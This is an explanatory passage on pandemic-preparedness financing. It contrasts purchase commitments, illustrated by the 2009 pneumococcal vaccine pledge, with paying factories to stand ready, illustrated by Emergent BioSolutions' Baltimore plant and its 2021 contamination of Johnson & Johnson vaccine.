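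Purchase commitments help with products that nobody buys until an emergency. In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidize vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. Manufacturers received up to $7 a dose at first, in return for supplying later doses at no more than $3.50. By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the vaccine. Manufacturers had nearly finished developing it when the scheme began, so the money mainly paid for factories. Unlike Moderna, these manufacturers were protected from a change of government, because the donors signed binding agreements and the World Bank guaranteed the funds. A similar promise to buy cheap far-UVC lamps or comfortable respirators could give manufacturers a reason to develop them.

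Purchase commitments are harder to write for an unknown virus because the buyer can't specify the vaccine, but the buyer can pay a factory to stand ready. The United States tried this with a Baltimore plant owned by Emergent BioSolutions, which began receiving federal money for it in 2012. During the Covid pandemic, the plant made two vaccines at once, and in 2021 a mix-up of ingredients ruined enough Johnson & Johnson vaccine for about 15 million doses. When a factory is mostly idle between emergencies, its staff get little practice and inspectors have little to check. The annual fee therefore has to cover regular production as well, which makes it larger and more tempting to cut in a year without an emergency.
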